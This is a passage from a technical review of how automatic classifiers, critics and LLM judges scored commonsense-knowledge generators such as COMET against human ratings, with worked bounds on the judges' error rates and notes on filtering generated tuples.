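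They trained their classifiers in the usual way, with random combinations as negative examples, and measured AUC. This is the probability, in per cent, that a classifier scores a randomly chosen plausible statement above a randomly chosen implausible one, so guessing gives 50. The best model reached 67.2, against 84.4 for people. It scored 78.2 on tuples from the knowledge bases and random combinations, 57.5 on tuples whose object came from ASER, and 52.3, barely better than guessing, on tuples that came entirely from ASER.

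Many of the model's mistakes were statements whose parts are related, but not in the way stated. For example, it accepted the claim that going to a nurse results in a headache, although the headache would normally be the reason for going. Random swaps usually combine unrelated parts, so they give a classifier few examples of this kind of error to learn from.

Some of the low score may come from bad labels. A follow-up paper, *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023), reported that the workers had often confused an intention with a consequence. Four graduate researchers labelled the new set, two for each tuple. It included 2,508 ASER candidates that a BERT-based classifier had scored at 0.9 or higher, and the researchers labelled only 23.9 per cent of these as plausible.

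A statement counted as plausible only if at least one researcher called it true always or often, so two votes for "sometimes" were not enough. This strict rule also applied to the candidates chosen without regard to the classifier's score. Among those that included at least one event from outside the knowledge bases, 11.9 per cent were plausible. If the full pool had the same share, the classifier gave a score of 0.9 or more to plausible candidates only about 2.3 times as often as to implausible ones. On a balanced test, a judge with 92.5 per cent accuracy and equal error rates accepts true statements about 12 times as often as false ones.

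Other models also did poorly on these candidates. Vera, a classifier trained specifically to judge commonsense statements, had an AUC of 68.2 on them, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT had 62.3. The human figure was 94.5, but this overstates human performance because each researcher's answers were compared with final labels based partly on those same answers.

### Near misses and current models

Language models have improved a great deal since then and now have little trouble with clearly absurd statements. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested them on sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina, intended to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible, respectively.

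The best judge was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with its reasoning setting on high. It chose the correct level for 28 of the 30 sentences in both the clearly plausible and clearly implausible groups. It was right on 17 of the 30 near misses, such as the hockey player, and only 9 of the 30 somewhat plausible sentences. It got 104 of the 120 sentences right when scored only on whether it called them plausible or implausible.

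Combining several judges did not help with the near misses. A majority vote among the six better set-ups was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-5.1 alone. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and all eleven set-ups in the study got the same five near misses wrong.

But people disagree about these sentences too. Eight student researchers rated all 120, and for 43 per cent of the near misses, most of the students chose one of the two plausible answers. Over the whole set, GPT-5.1 agreed with the students as much as they agreed with one another, at 0.53 on the scale where 0 is chance agreement. So for some of its apparent errors, people would not accept the intended answer either.

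Opinions about plausibility can also change without any new facts. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that both people and language models changed their ratings of possible answers to commonsense questions when given arguments for or against an answer, written by a language model.

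## How COMET's output was scored and how far people agreed

The classifier's results on test tuples and Wikipedia candidates do not show how it judged COMET's own statements. The COMET paper offers more direct evidence, because Bosselut and colleagues had both the classifier and paid workers judge the output of five generators. They published only totals, not verdicts on individual tuples, but if the workers were mostly right, the totals are enough to work out some of the errors the classifier must have made.

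### One completion for each prompt

Bosselut and colleagues removed the objects from the 1,200 true tuples in Li and colleagues' test set, leaving a subject and a relation as each prompt. The generator wrote one completion for each prompt by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable word at each step. The released version of Bilinear AVG then gave each completed tuple a probability, and the automatic score is the percentage of tuples that reached 0.5. The score did not depend on the removed objects, so a completion could differ from the original and still count as correct.

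For the human score, five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each completed tuple and marked it valid or not valid:

human score = number of "valid" votes / (5 × number of tuples)

COMET's human score of 91.69 per cent is a share of votes, not of tuples. If four of the five workers accept a tuple, it adds 0.8 to the count, whereas under a majority vote it would add 1. The same score could correspond to a majority vote accepting anywhere from 86 to 100 per cent of the tuples. The figure would be 86 per cent if the accepted tuples had five valid votes each and the rejected ones had two, and 100 per cent if every tuple had at least three. The paper gives no figure for how often the five workers agreed.

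Five votes on each of 1,200 tuples make 6,000 votes, but four of the five published human scores don't correspond to a whole number of votes out of 6,000, so a few votes are probably missing.

Greedy decoding tends to produce a generator's safest answers. Bosselut and colleagues compared several decoding methods on ATOMIC. Workers accepted 77.5 per cent of COMET's greedy completions, 56.5 per cent when the model proposed its ten most likely candidates for each prompt, and 43.6 per cent when it wrote ten by picking each word at random from the ten most probable. Some of this drop is an artefact, because the right answer to many ATOMIC prompts is "none", which can appear only once in a list of ten different candidates. For ConceptNet, the paper reports scores for greedy completions only, so they measure only how good COMET's first answer is.

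Most of the prompts also used subjects that appeared in the training data. *Commonsense Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Selection or Generation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that only 2.8 per cent of the subjects in the ConceptNet test set were missing from it.

### Two scores for five generators

Two of the five generators were LSTMs. The one-way LSTM learned to predict the object from the subject and relation. The two-way LSTM, a version of a 2018 model by Saito and colleagues, also learned to predict the subject from the object and relation. The other three were forms of COMET. The main version started from GPT's weights and represented each relation in words such as "is a". Another started from random weights, so it had no pre-training on ordinary text. The third represented each relation by a single new symbol.

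| Generator | Classifier score (%) | Human score (%) | Difference | Tuples not in the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way LSTM | 60.83 | 63.86 | −3.03 | 86.25 |
| Two-way LSTM | 57.17 | 53.95 | +3.22 | 86.25 |
| COMET without pre-training | 89.25 | 83.49 | +5.76 | 36.17 |
| COMET with relation symbols | 95.17 | 92.11 | +3.06 | 56.42 |
| COMET | 95.25 | 91.69 | +3.56 | 59.25 |

The differences come from subtracting figures in the published table. The classifier scored four of the generators higher than the workers did, and one lower.

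Bosselut and colleagues use the human score to answer the worry about adversarial generations. That score rules out the worst case, in which COMET writes mostly nonsense that the classifier accepts, but it doesn't show that the classifier caught COMET's mistakes. The classifier marked 4.75 per cent of COMET's tuples as wrong, while the workers' votes put the figure at 8.31 per cent. The two scores look close because both are near 100, but the classifier's estimate of the error rate is more than two-fifths lower than the workers' estimate.

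### Agreement across generators

Generators that the classifier scored higher also tended to get higher human scores. The paper doesn't report a correlation, but the scores in its table have one of about 0.99, where 1 would mean that the five generators lie on a straight rising line when one score is plotted against the other. The classifier and the workers ordered nine of the ten possible pairs of generators the same way.

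Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the COMET models and the LSTMs. All three COMET models score above 83 per cent on both measures, and both LSTMs score below 64. A judge that ignored the tuples and gave every COMET model a 1 and every LSTM a 0 would still have a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores in the table.

Researchers in machine translation have run into the same difficulty. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that automatic measures of translation quality correlated at up to 0.9 with human judgements across a large group of systems, but much less among the few best, and that some correlations among the best four were negative. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) also points out that one very bad or very good system can raise a correlation a great deal. It adds that human scores contain noise, so a high correlation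 may be partly luck and may not return if researchers collect the ratings again.

The classifier and the workers rank the models in the COMET table in the same order, except for the top two. The classifier accepted 1,143 tuples from COMET and 1,142 from the version with relation symbols. The workers favored the version with relation symbols by 0.42 percentage points, or about 25 votes in 6,000. Even if all the votes were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly one percentage point, and votes on the same tuple are surely not independent. Neither measure can separate the two models, so the swap isn't evidence against the classifier. But researchers usually want an automatic score to compare two good generators, and the table contains only one such comparison.

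The classifier and human scores match less well on the size of the gaps between models than on the models' order. The two LSTMs differ by 3.7 points in classifier score and 9.9 in human score. COMET without pre-training is 28.4 points above the one-way LSTM in classifier score but only 19.6 above it in human score.

*Connecting the Dots* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) used Bilinear AVG to score two versions of a different generator. The scores again put the versions in the right order but got the size of the gap between them wrong. The generator writes a chain of tuples that links two phrases, such as a question's topic and one of its possible answers. One version started from the language model GPT-2, and the other was trained from scratch. For each version, the researchers averaged the classifier's probabilities for the tuples that were not in ConceptNet. Three annotators also rated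 the validity of 50 chains from each version on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

| Source of the questions | Measure | Started from GPT-2 (%) | Trained from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Classifier's average probability | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Human rating | 89.2 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Classifier's average probability | 57.7 | 50.6 |
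| OpenBookQA | Human rating | 84.9 | 53.7 |

The annotators' average ratings of the two versions differ by about 30 points, while the classifier's averages differ by 6 or 7. The two scales aren't the same, since one averages probabilities and the other averages ratings, and the annotators rated whole chains, including any tuples already in ConceptNet. An average probability of 59 per cent also doesn't show how many tuples passed the threshold of 0.5. Still, anyone with only the classifier's figures would have thought the two versions nearly equal, although one chain from the weaker version included the claim that committing perjury causes people to make peace.

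### Agreement on single tuples

A judge can be wrong about many individual statements and still rank generators well, provided its mistakes affect all the generators about equally. But its mistakes may also favour one generator and make the ranking wrong.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied both kinds of agreement with current models. Five language models judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their request. The answers came from nine systems. On single comparisons, the judges agreed with the users only slightly better than chance, with a median of 0.22 on the scale where 0 is chance. Yet two of the judges ranked the nine systems almost as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lowest correlation was 0.17. Han and Kim had predicted before the study that the median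 rank correlation would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

They then simulated judges that disagreed with the users as often as the real judges did, but on randomly chosen comparisons. Every real judge's rank correlation fell within the simulated range. So nine systems were too few to show, from the ranking alone, whether a judge's errors were random or favoured particular systems, and the COMET table has only five systems.

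Nor do the totals in that table reveal how often the classifier and the workers agreed about a given tuple. Both accepted nearly everything that COMET wrote, which makes a high rate of agreement almost unavoidable. If the classifier's verdicts had nothing to do with the workers' votes, a verdict and a vote on the same tuple would still match with probability

0.9525 × 0.9169 + 0.0475 × 0.0831 = 0.877

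or 87.7 per cent of the time. The first product is the chance that both accept and the second is the chance that both reject. This calculation uses only the published totals, and those totals allow any rate of agreement from 86.9 to 96.4 per cent. On the scale where 0 is chance, that is a range from −0.06 to 0.71. The classifier may have recognised a good part of COMET's errors, or it may have rejected 57 tuples more or less at random.

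The one-way LSTM would be a better subject for such a check. The classifier and the workers each rejected over a third of its tuples, so unrelated verdicts would match only 53 per cent of the time, and real skill in the classifier would be easier to see. Bosselut and colleagues had the data for this check, since the classifier could score every tuple that received five votes in the human evaluation. Counting the votes for the tuples that the classifier rejected would show how far it agreed with the workers on each of the five generators.

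### Error rates that fit the totals

The totals do put limits on the classifier's error rates. Let π be the share of a generator's statements that are true, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Solving the earlier formula for the acceptance rate for π gives

π = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate from an imperfect test how common a condition is. If the error rates are accurate, it turns an automatic score into an estimate of the true share.

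In Li and colleagues' test, the classifier judged 92.5 per cent of the tuples correctly. If its errors were split evenly, it accepted 92.5 per cent of the true tuples and 7.5 per cent of the false ones. At those rates, a generator that wrote only true statements would have an acceptance rate of 92.5 per cent. COMET's was 95.25 per cent, so using those rates in the formula gives an impossible true share of 103 per cent.

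The classifier's errors may not have been split evenly between true and false tuples. Half of the test tuples were true, so an accuracy of 92.5 per cent means it accepted true tuples at a rate 85 percentage points higher than false ones, but doesn't determine either rate. COMET's expected score is highest if the classifier accepted every true test tuple and 15 per cent of the false ones. If 91.69 per cent of COMET's tuples are true, as the workers' votes suggest, the classifier would then accept 0.9169 + 0.0831 × 0.15, or 92.9 per cent, of them, which is still below 95.25 per cent.

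The next table repeats the calculation for all five generators, with each generator's human score in place of π. Only the last column comes directly from the paper.

| Generator | Expected score, errors split evenly (%) | Highest possible score at 92.5% accuracy (%) | Actual classifier score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way LSTM | 61.8 | 69.3 | 60.83 |
| Two-way LSTM | 53.4 | 60.9 | 57.17 |
| COMET without pre-training | 78.5 | 86.0 | 89.25 |
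| COMET with relation symbols | 85.8 | 93.3 | 95.17 |
| COMET | 85.4 | 92.9 | 95.25 |

The test-set error rates predict the LSTMs' scores to within one point for the first and four for the second. For the COMET models, the predictions are about ten points too low, and no way of splitting the errors closes the gap. The change of threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Bosselut and colleagues used 0.5 for all five generators. The classifier must have performed differently on COMET's output than on the test set. Perhaps COMET's true tuples were easier to recognise than those in the test, or its false ones were more convincing than random swaps, and quite possibly both.

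A simple argument shows how many false tuples the classifier must have accepted. It can't accept more true tuples than there are. If 91.69 per cent of COMET's output is true, then at most 91.69 of the 95.25 percentage points come from true tuples, and the rest must come from the 8.31 per cent that is false:

FPR ≥ (95.25 − 91.69) / (100 − 91.69) = 3.56 / 8.31 ≈ 43 per cent

COMET wrote about 1,100 true tuples and 100 false ones. The classifier accepted 1,143 tuples, so at least 43 of those were false.

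The real false positive rate is higher if the classifier also rejected some true tuples, because it must then have accepted more false ones to reach the same total. For each percentage point that the true positive rate falls, the false positive rate has to rise by 11 points. If the true positive rate was 98 per cent, the classifier must have accepted 65 per cent of the false tuples, and if it was 96 per cent, 87 per cent.

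The same calculation gives a lower bound of 39 per cent for COMET with relation symbols, 35 per cent for COMET without pre-training, 7 per cent for the two-way LSTM and 0 for the one-way LSTM. Because these are only minimums, they don't show which generator fooled the classifier most often. The one-way LSTM's total is possible without any false acceptances, but the classifier may still have accepted many of that model's false tuples and rejected as many true ones.

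The bounds do show that no single pair of error rates fits every generator. COMET's total requires a particular true positive rate for each possible false positive rate, and the false positive rate was at least 43 per cent. If the classifier had had the same pair of rates on the one-way LSTM's output, the LSTM would have scored at least 79 per cent, but it scored 61. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct all later scores assumes that the rates are the same for every model judged. If the human scores are right, that assumption is false for these five generators.

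### Errors in the human votes

All of these bounds are calculated as if the human score were the true share, and they are sensitive to that score. If COMET's human score had been one percentage point higher, the bound would be 35 per cent, and if it had been one point lower, the bound would be 49 per cent.

Workers also make mistakes, which affect the lower bound on the share of false tuples the classifier accepted. If they wrongly rejected just 3.7 per cent of COMET's true tuples and accepted no false ones, then 95.25 per cent of its output was true, the classifier's score was exactly right, and the bound is zero. Accepting false tuples raises the bound. If the workers recognised every true tuple but also accepted a fifth of the false ones, only 89.6 per cent of the output was true, and the classifier accepted at least 54 per cent of the false tuples.

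Using votes to decide which tuples are true adds more uncertainty. If a tuple counts as true when most of the five workers accept it, the true share could be anywhere between 86 and 100 per cent, as calculated above, and the lower bound anywhere between 66 per cent and zero. Whichever tuples are true, at least 43 per cent of the workers' "not valid" votes went to tuples that the classifier accepted, though either the worker or the classifier could have been wrong in each case.

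Han and Kim faced the same ambiguity with far better judges. They used three language models from different companies, and in comparisons where all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user's vote 15.8 per cent of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 per cent. The judges may share a bias, or some users may have preferred an answer that most readers would consider worse, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which. Han and Kim suspect that unusual votes explain much of the shared disagreement, because when the votes were combined into 23 comparisons between systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. Random errors by the COMET workers would likewise largely cancel out over 6,000 votes, but a general tendency to be strict or lenient would not.

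The plausibility marks in the COMET paper seem somewhat lenient. An annotator who checked a random sample of COMET's new tuples accepted (happiness, IsA, feel), (dental chair, AtLocation, dentist) and (print on printer, HasPrerequisite, get printer). The intended meaning of each is clear, but a strict rater might well reject them. That annotator was not one of the five workers, so the marks only hint at how the workers voted.

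### Copied tuples and shared training data

COMET and the classifier that judged it were both trained on tuples from ConceptNet. Li and colleagues describe the released classifier's 300,000 training tuples as an enlarged version of the 100,000 used to train COMET, so the larger set probably contains most or all of the smaller one.

Only 59.25 per cent of COMET's 1,200 tuples were new. The other 489 were copies of tuples in its training set. The classifier was very likely trained on these same 489 with the label "true", so its approval of them is closer to reproducing a training label than to checking a fact.

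The paper doesn't give separate scores for copies and new tuples, but the totals limit what those scores could be. If the classifier accepted all 489 copies, it accepted 654 of the 711 new tuples, or 92 per cent. If the workers also accepted all the copies, they accepted 86 per cent of the new tuples. The gap would then be 6 points on the new tuples, compared with 3.6 on the full set, where the copies dilute it. Since ConceptNet contains errors, the workers probably rejected some copies, which would put their score for the new tuples above 86 per cent.

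The table offers a little support for the idea that copying explains why the classifier scored the COMET models higher than people did, but five generators are too few to settle the question. COMET without pre-training copied the most, with 64 per cent of its tuples already in the training data, and its classifier score exceeded its human score by the most, 5.76 points. The two LSTMs, though, copied equally often, at 14 per cent, and their gaps between classifier and human scores differ by 6 points.

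COMET's new tuples were almost entirely new links between familiar phrases. Wang, Wu and colleagues searched the training data for the objects in the same 1,200 outputs, ignoring capital letters, and found 1,157 of them (96.4 per cent). For each of the other 43, they found a similar or better phrase in the training data by hand. For example, for the goal of reading a newspaper, COMET wrote "know about current event", and the training data contains "learn about current event". They conclude that COMET produced no object with a new meaning.

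Nearly all the phrases Bilinear AVG had to score were in its training data, which should help it judge them. Familiar phrases alone would not guarantee approval, since the classifier had also learned to reject random recombinations of ConceptNet phrases. The risk is that both models learned the same mistaken patterns from the tuples they shared, such as a tendency to place household items in the fridge.

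*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a modern version of the problem. Developers often train one language model on text written by another, then have a third model judge the result. The paper calls it "preference leakage" when the score is inflated because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. Comparing the judge with an unrelated judge of similar ability reveals the inflation. COMET was linked to its judge by a shared database rather than a related model, but the same comparison would apply. Bosselut and colleagues had no second classifier trained on other data, so the workers were their only unrelated judges.

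Sharing a developer with the judge doesn't always raise a system's score. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own developers more than the users did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its developer's systems less than the users did, and GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for its own developer's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

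Bosselut and colleagues examined whether quality fell as COMET's output differed more from its training data. For each new tuple that COMET generated for the development set, they found the training tuple with the same subject and relation whose object was most similar. They counted the word changes needed to turn one object into the other, leaving out common words such as "of", and divided by the length of the longer phrase. This distance is 0 for identical objects and 1 for objects with no words in common. Over 75 per cent of the new tuples had a distance of at least 0.5.

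A small change in wording can produce a distance that large, because ConceptNet phrases average only about two words. By this measure, "food" and "type of food" are 0.5 apart, and two one-word synonyms are 1 apart, the maximum. The paper's example of a simplified copy, "save life" for "save person life", has a distance of 0.33.

The paper plots quality against this distance, but the quality figures again come from the classifier, Bilinear AVG, so the plot isn't independent support for the classifier's score. If the classifier accepts unfamiliar false tuples too easily, that error also keeps the line on the plot high. Splitting the workers' votes by distance would have avoided this circularity.

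### How people rate human-written tuples

A human score of 91.69 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score tuples written by other people. Bosselut and colleagues report this comparison for ATOMIC, where workers accepted 86.2 per cent of the human-written entries and 77.5 per cent of COMET's greedy completions. COMET therefore scored 8.7 points below the human-written entries, or about 90 per cent of their score.

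The share of human-written completions that the workers accepted varied with the relation, from 78.4 per cent for how one might describe person X to 95.2 per cent for how X feels afterwards. The workers accepted more of COMET's completions (85.6 per cent) than human-written ones (82.0 per cent) for what X needs to do before an event. The most probable completion is often safe and general, whereas people sometimes write something more specific that another person finds odd.

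The ConceptNet table has no row for human-written tuples, although the abstract of the COMET paper describes both results as approaching human performance. If the workers would have accepted 92 per cent of ConceptNet's own test tuples, then COMET had already matched those tuples, and many of the 8.31 per cent of votes that rejected its output may reflect the workers' habits rather than COMET's errors. If they would have accepted 99 per cent, most of those votes probably reflect real errors, and the bound of 43 per cent deserves more trust.

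A later study by Hwang and colleagues supplies a rough substitute. Workers rated 3,000 random tuples from ConceptNet's commonsense part, and the majority accepted 88.6 per cent, rejected 7.5 per cent and gave no judgement on 3.9 per cent. Without the unjudged tuples, the share accepted is 92.2 per cent, very close to COMET's score. The match may be a coincidence. Hwang and colleagues used the majority of three votes and a four-point scale, and they drew their tuples at random, whereas COMET's prompts came from the tuples with ConceptNet's highest confidence scores. Li and colleagues' annotator rated high-confidence tuples clearly above medium-confidence ones, so the ceiling for the COMET test is probably higher than for a random sample.

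Acceptance rates also varied by relation. Workers accepted 96.3 per cent of ConceptNet's UsedFor tuples, but only 77.5 per cent of HasA and 71.9 per cent of PartOf tuples. Two equally skilled generators could therefore get different human scores just because one was given more PartOf prompts. All five generators in the COMET paper were given the same prompts, so this variation affects the ceiling on their scores but not the comparison between them.

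Hwang and colleagues also trained two newer COMET models on ConceptNet, based on the language models GPT2-XL and BART, and tested them only on subjects absent from the training data. Workers accepted 74.5 per cent of the tuples from the GPT2-XL model and 75.5 per cent from the BART model, compared with 88.6 per cent of those from ConceptNet itself under the same rating procedure. Almost all of the original COMET's test subjects had appeared in its training data, so its 91.69 per cent is a poor guide to how often people would accept its statements about other subjects.

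## Judges trained on human verdicts and used as filters

The classifier that scored COMET was trained on false statements made by random swaps, not on COMET's own output. A judge can learn a generator's mistakes if people first label a sample of its output. West and colleagues trained such a judge, which they call a critic, to filter the 6.46 million tuples that GPT-3 had generated in ATOMIC's style.

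### Training the critic

They drew 10,000 of the tuples at random and had one worker judge each. These labels cost about $340, by the same estimate that puts the cost of rating the whole collection at roughly $660,000. They used 8,000 labels for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing. The critic is a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, that had been trained on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other before it was trained on the tuples.

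West and colleagues measured the critic by average precision, which depends only on how the critic ranks the test tuples. To compute it, one goes down the ranking from the highest score, records at each acceptable tuple the share of tuples so far that are acceptable, and averages these shares. If the first, third and fourth of four tuples are acceptable, the result is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 81 per cent. A random ranking's score is about equal to the share of test tuples that are acceptable.

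To find out what the critic relied on, they also tested versions that saw only part of each tuple.

| What the critic could use | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 79.3 |
| Object only | 81.9 |
| Subject only | 86.2 |
| Subject and object, scored separately | 87.1 |
| Subject and object together | 94.0 |

Some of GPT-3's tuples are bad because one part is odd on its own, such as the event "PersonX has a fire in the bath". Others join two sensible parts illogically, as in the claim that X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Only the full critic can catch the second kind, because the other scores don't compare the two parts. Yet scoring the parts separately gives 7.8 of the 14.7 points that the full critic gains over a random ranking. So about half of the critic's advantage comes from spotting awkward phrases, and it would lose that half if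 the generator produced fluent phrases but joined them illogically.

### The trade-off between size and quality

A filter keeps the tuples that the critic scores above some threshold. West and colleagues tried several thresholds and used human ratings to measure the quality of the remaining tuples. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Filter | Tuples kept (millions) | Accepted by raters (%) | Acceptable tuples kept (%) | Unacceptable tuples kept (%) |
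|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 78.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Mildest | 5.1 | 88.4 | 88 | 42 |
| Second | 4.4 | 91.5 | 79 | 27 |
| Third | 3.0 | 95.3 | 56 | 10 |
| Strictest | 2.5 | 96.4 | 47 | 6 |

The unfiltered collection contains 6.5 × 0.785 = 5.10 million acceptable tuples and 1.40 million others, including a few that the raters felt unable to judge. The strictest filter leaves 2.5 × 0.964 = 2.41 million acceptable tuples and 0.09 million others. The filter keeps 2.41 / 5.10, or 47 per cent, of the acceptable tuples and 0.09 / 1.40, or 6 per cent, of the rest.

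These two percentages are the critic's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) at that threshold. If π is the share of acceptable tuples before filtering, then

precision after filtering = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The denominator is the acceptance rate. The same relation is easier to use as a ratio, since filtering multiplies the number of acceptable tuples per unacceptable one by TPR / FPR. GPT-3 wrote 3.65 acceptable tuples for every unacceptable one. The mildest filter multiplies this ratio by 2.1, and the strictest multiplies it by 7.3, raising it to about 27 to 1.

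The accuracy of the filtered output depends as much on the generator as on the filter. With the strictest filter's error rates, filtering would raise accuracy from 50 to 88 per cent for one generator, and from 20 to 65 per cent for a weaker one. In practice, the filter's error rates would probably change with the generator too, as they did in the COMET paper.

The strictest filter also wastes good material, since about 2.7 million of the 4 million tuples it removes were acceptable. Generating more tuples to make up the loss is cheap, at a tenth of a cent each.

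### Human ratings of the filtered tuples

The acceptance figures in the table come from human raters, not from the critic, which would have passed every tuple it had selected. Three workers rated each of 3,000 random tuples, a number chosen so that at least 1,000 would survive the strictest filter. Almost none of these were in the critic's training data, since random samples of 3,000 and 10,000 from 6.46 million tuples would share only about five. With about 1,000 ratings, the margin of error on 96.4 per cent is about one point, so the improvement is far too large to be chance. Human-written tuples from ATOMIC 2020 scored 86.8 per cent under the same procedure, lower than any of the filtered sets.

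The ratings can't reveal mistakes that the workers tend to make, because the workers who labelled the training sample and those who rated the results came from the same marketplace and answered the same questions. If such workers often accept a certain kind of false statement, the critic learns to accept it, and the later raters approve it too. The workers agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, and each training label was a single worker's opinion.

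West and colleagues tested whether their filter kept only safe, repetitive statements by removing tuples until no two objects given for the same subject and relation had much wording in common. The varied subset that remained made up 68 per cent of the unfiltered collection and 80 per cent of the most strictly filtered one. To explain the rise, they suggest that GPT-3 may use stock sentence patterns when it writes nonsense. But even a random filter would produce some of the rise. GPT-3 wrote an average of 5.6 objects for each subject and relation, and the strictest filter leaves about 2.2, so there are fewer chances for two of them to overlap. The varied subset itself shrank from 4.38 million to 2.00 million tuples.

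Filtering also improved models trained on the tuples. Raters accepted 78.4 per cent of the completions from a GPT2-XL model trained on the unfiltered collection, 82.9 per cent when it was trained on the filtered set of 4.4 million and 87.5 per cent with the filtered set of 2.5 million. They accepted 73.3 per cent of GPT-3's completions on the same 1,000 prompts.

West and colleagues also trained a separate critic for each of four sources of tuples, using 1,400 labels apiece. For tuples from language models, keeping the better-scoring half raised precision from 64.7 to 84.7 per cent for T5-11B, from 71.7 to 88.0 for GPT-J and from 79.3 to 90.7 for GPT-3. For human-written tuples, precision rose from 84.0 to 88.7. With only the top tenth kept, GPT-3 reached 100 per cent while the others levelled off at 90 to 93. That difference amounts to at most three errors per source, because a tenth of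 each 300-tuple test set is only 30 tuples.

### A large collection with a weaker classifier

Human labels don't guarantee a good filter. *TransOMCS* (Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) extracted 18.5 million tuples from ASER, a network of events drawn from text. It first found grammatical patterns that link the two phrases of known ConceptNet tuples, then collected other phrases that fit the same patterns. To rank the results, the researchers trained a BERT-based classifier on about 26,000 labelled tuples. Five workers judged up to 1,000 extracted tuples for each relation, and a tuple counted as plausible if at least four approved it. Nearly 8,000 of the labelled tuples appear to be known ones from Open Mind Common Sense, added as positive examples.

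The classifier was right on 73 per cent of a test with equal numbers of plausible and implausible tuples. Zhang and colleagues then had workers rate 100 tuples from each of several parts of the ranking. The workers rated 87 per cent as plausible in the top 1 per cent, 74 per cent in the top 10 per cent and 56 per cent in the whole collection. The ranking evidently helped, although samples of 100 have a margin of error of up to ten points.

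Hwang and colleagues had workers rate 3,000 random tuples from the whole collection. The majority accepted only 41.7 per cent and rejected 53.4 per cent. For MadeOf, they accepted 15.9 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 56 to 41.7 per cent, and the voting rule should have raised the later figure, since a majority of three is easier to reach than four votes out of five. The later workers chose from a scale that ran from "always" to "invalid", which may have made them more critical than a simple question about plausibility would. Whatever the cause, the lower starting share limits what the classifier can achieve. If its errors on the balanced test were evenly split, it accepted plausible tuples 2.7 times as often as implausible ones, which would raise the plausible share from 41.7 to only 66 per cent.

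Hwang and colleagues also trained COMET models on TransOMCS after dropping tuples with a confidence score below 0.5. People accepted 26.9 per cent of the completions from the GPT2-XL version and 23.8 per cent from the BART version, compared with 28.7 per cent from GPT2-XL without any tuple training. The two trained models had learned to reproduce TransOMCS, including its errors, so they did much better when their completions were compared automatically with the collection's own tuples. Their BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, was about 0.68, higher than that of the models trained on any of the other collections.

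### NovaCOMET and the value of a confident critic

The 2021 method was less useful on output from a stronger generator. In *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) used newer OpenAI models to write about 2.2 million statements, each with a situation, a question and an answer. They collected 20,000 human labels, again with one worker per example, and trained a critic on them. When three workers judged the same 200 examples, their agreement was only 0.32.

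The researchers kept statements to which the critic gave at least a 0.99 probability of being plausible. More than half passed, which they took as a sign that the collection was already good, but an overconfident critic could produce the same acceptance rate.

They then trained one model on everything and another on the filtered half, and had people rate 100 outputs from each on several tasks. The ratings range from 0 to 1.

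| Task | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered half |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an ATOMIC 2020 tuple | 0.847 | 0.848 |
| Draw an inference from a dialogue | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Explain an event in a story | 0.928 | 0.916 |
| Fill a gap in a story | 0.814 | 0.827 |

With 100 outputs per task, none of these differences is convincing. The generator may have made too few mistakes for a filter to matter. If 95 per cent of its statements were acceptable, even a filter as selective as the strictest one from 2021 could add only four points. The labels may have been too noisy, or the loss of half the training data may have cancelled out the gain in quality, and the ratings don't show which of these explanations is right.

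### Steering text with a weak scorer

Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023), in *BOOST*, went beyond filtering and used a judge to influence each word as the generator wrote it. The task was to write a sensible sentence containing given words, such as "open", "hand", "oyster" and "glove". Their scorer never learned from human verdicts. It extracts tuples from a sentence and has COMET propose 128 objects for each subject and relation. The tuple's score is

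score = max cos(e(t), e(tⱼ))

where t is the object in the sentence, tⱼ is one of COMET's proposals, e turns a phrase into a vector, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. The sentence gets the average score of its tuples. COMET, which another classifier had judged in 2019, is here part of the judge.

The scorer's rank correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.28 when a small model extracted the tuples and 0.30 when GPT-3.5 did. Correcting the tuples by hand raised it to 0.37, so extraction errors explain only part of the weak correlation. Tian and colleagues note that similarity between phrases sometimes does not match human judgement.

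Tian and colleagues trained a small second model to predict the final score from an unfinished sentence, and used it to steer the generator. At each step, they multiplied the generator's probability for a word by this prediction, which made words predicted to lead to a higher score more likely. Because this pushes the output towards sentences the scorer rates highly, they also asked people to rate how sensible the sentences were, from 1 to 4.

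| Generator | Scorer, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|
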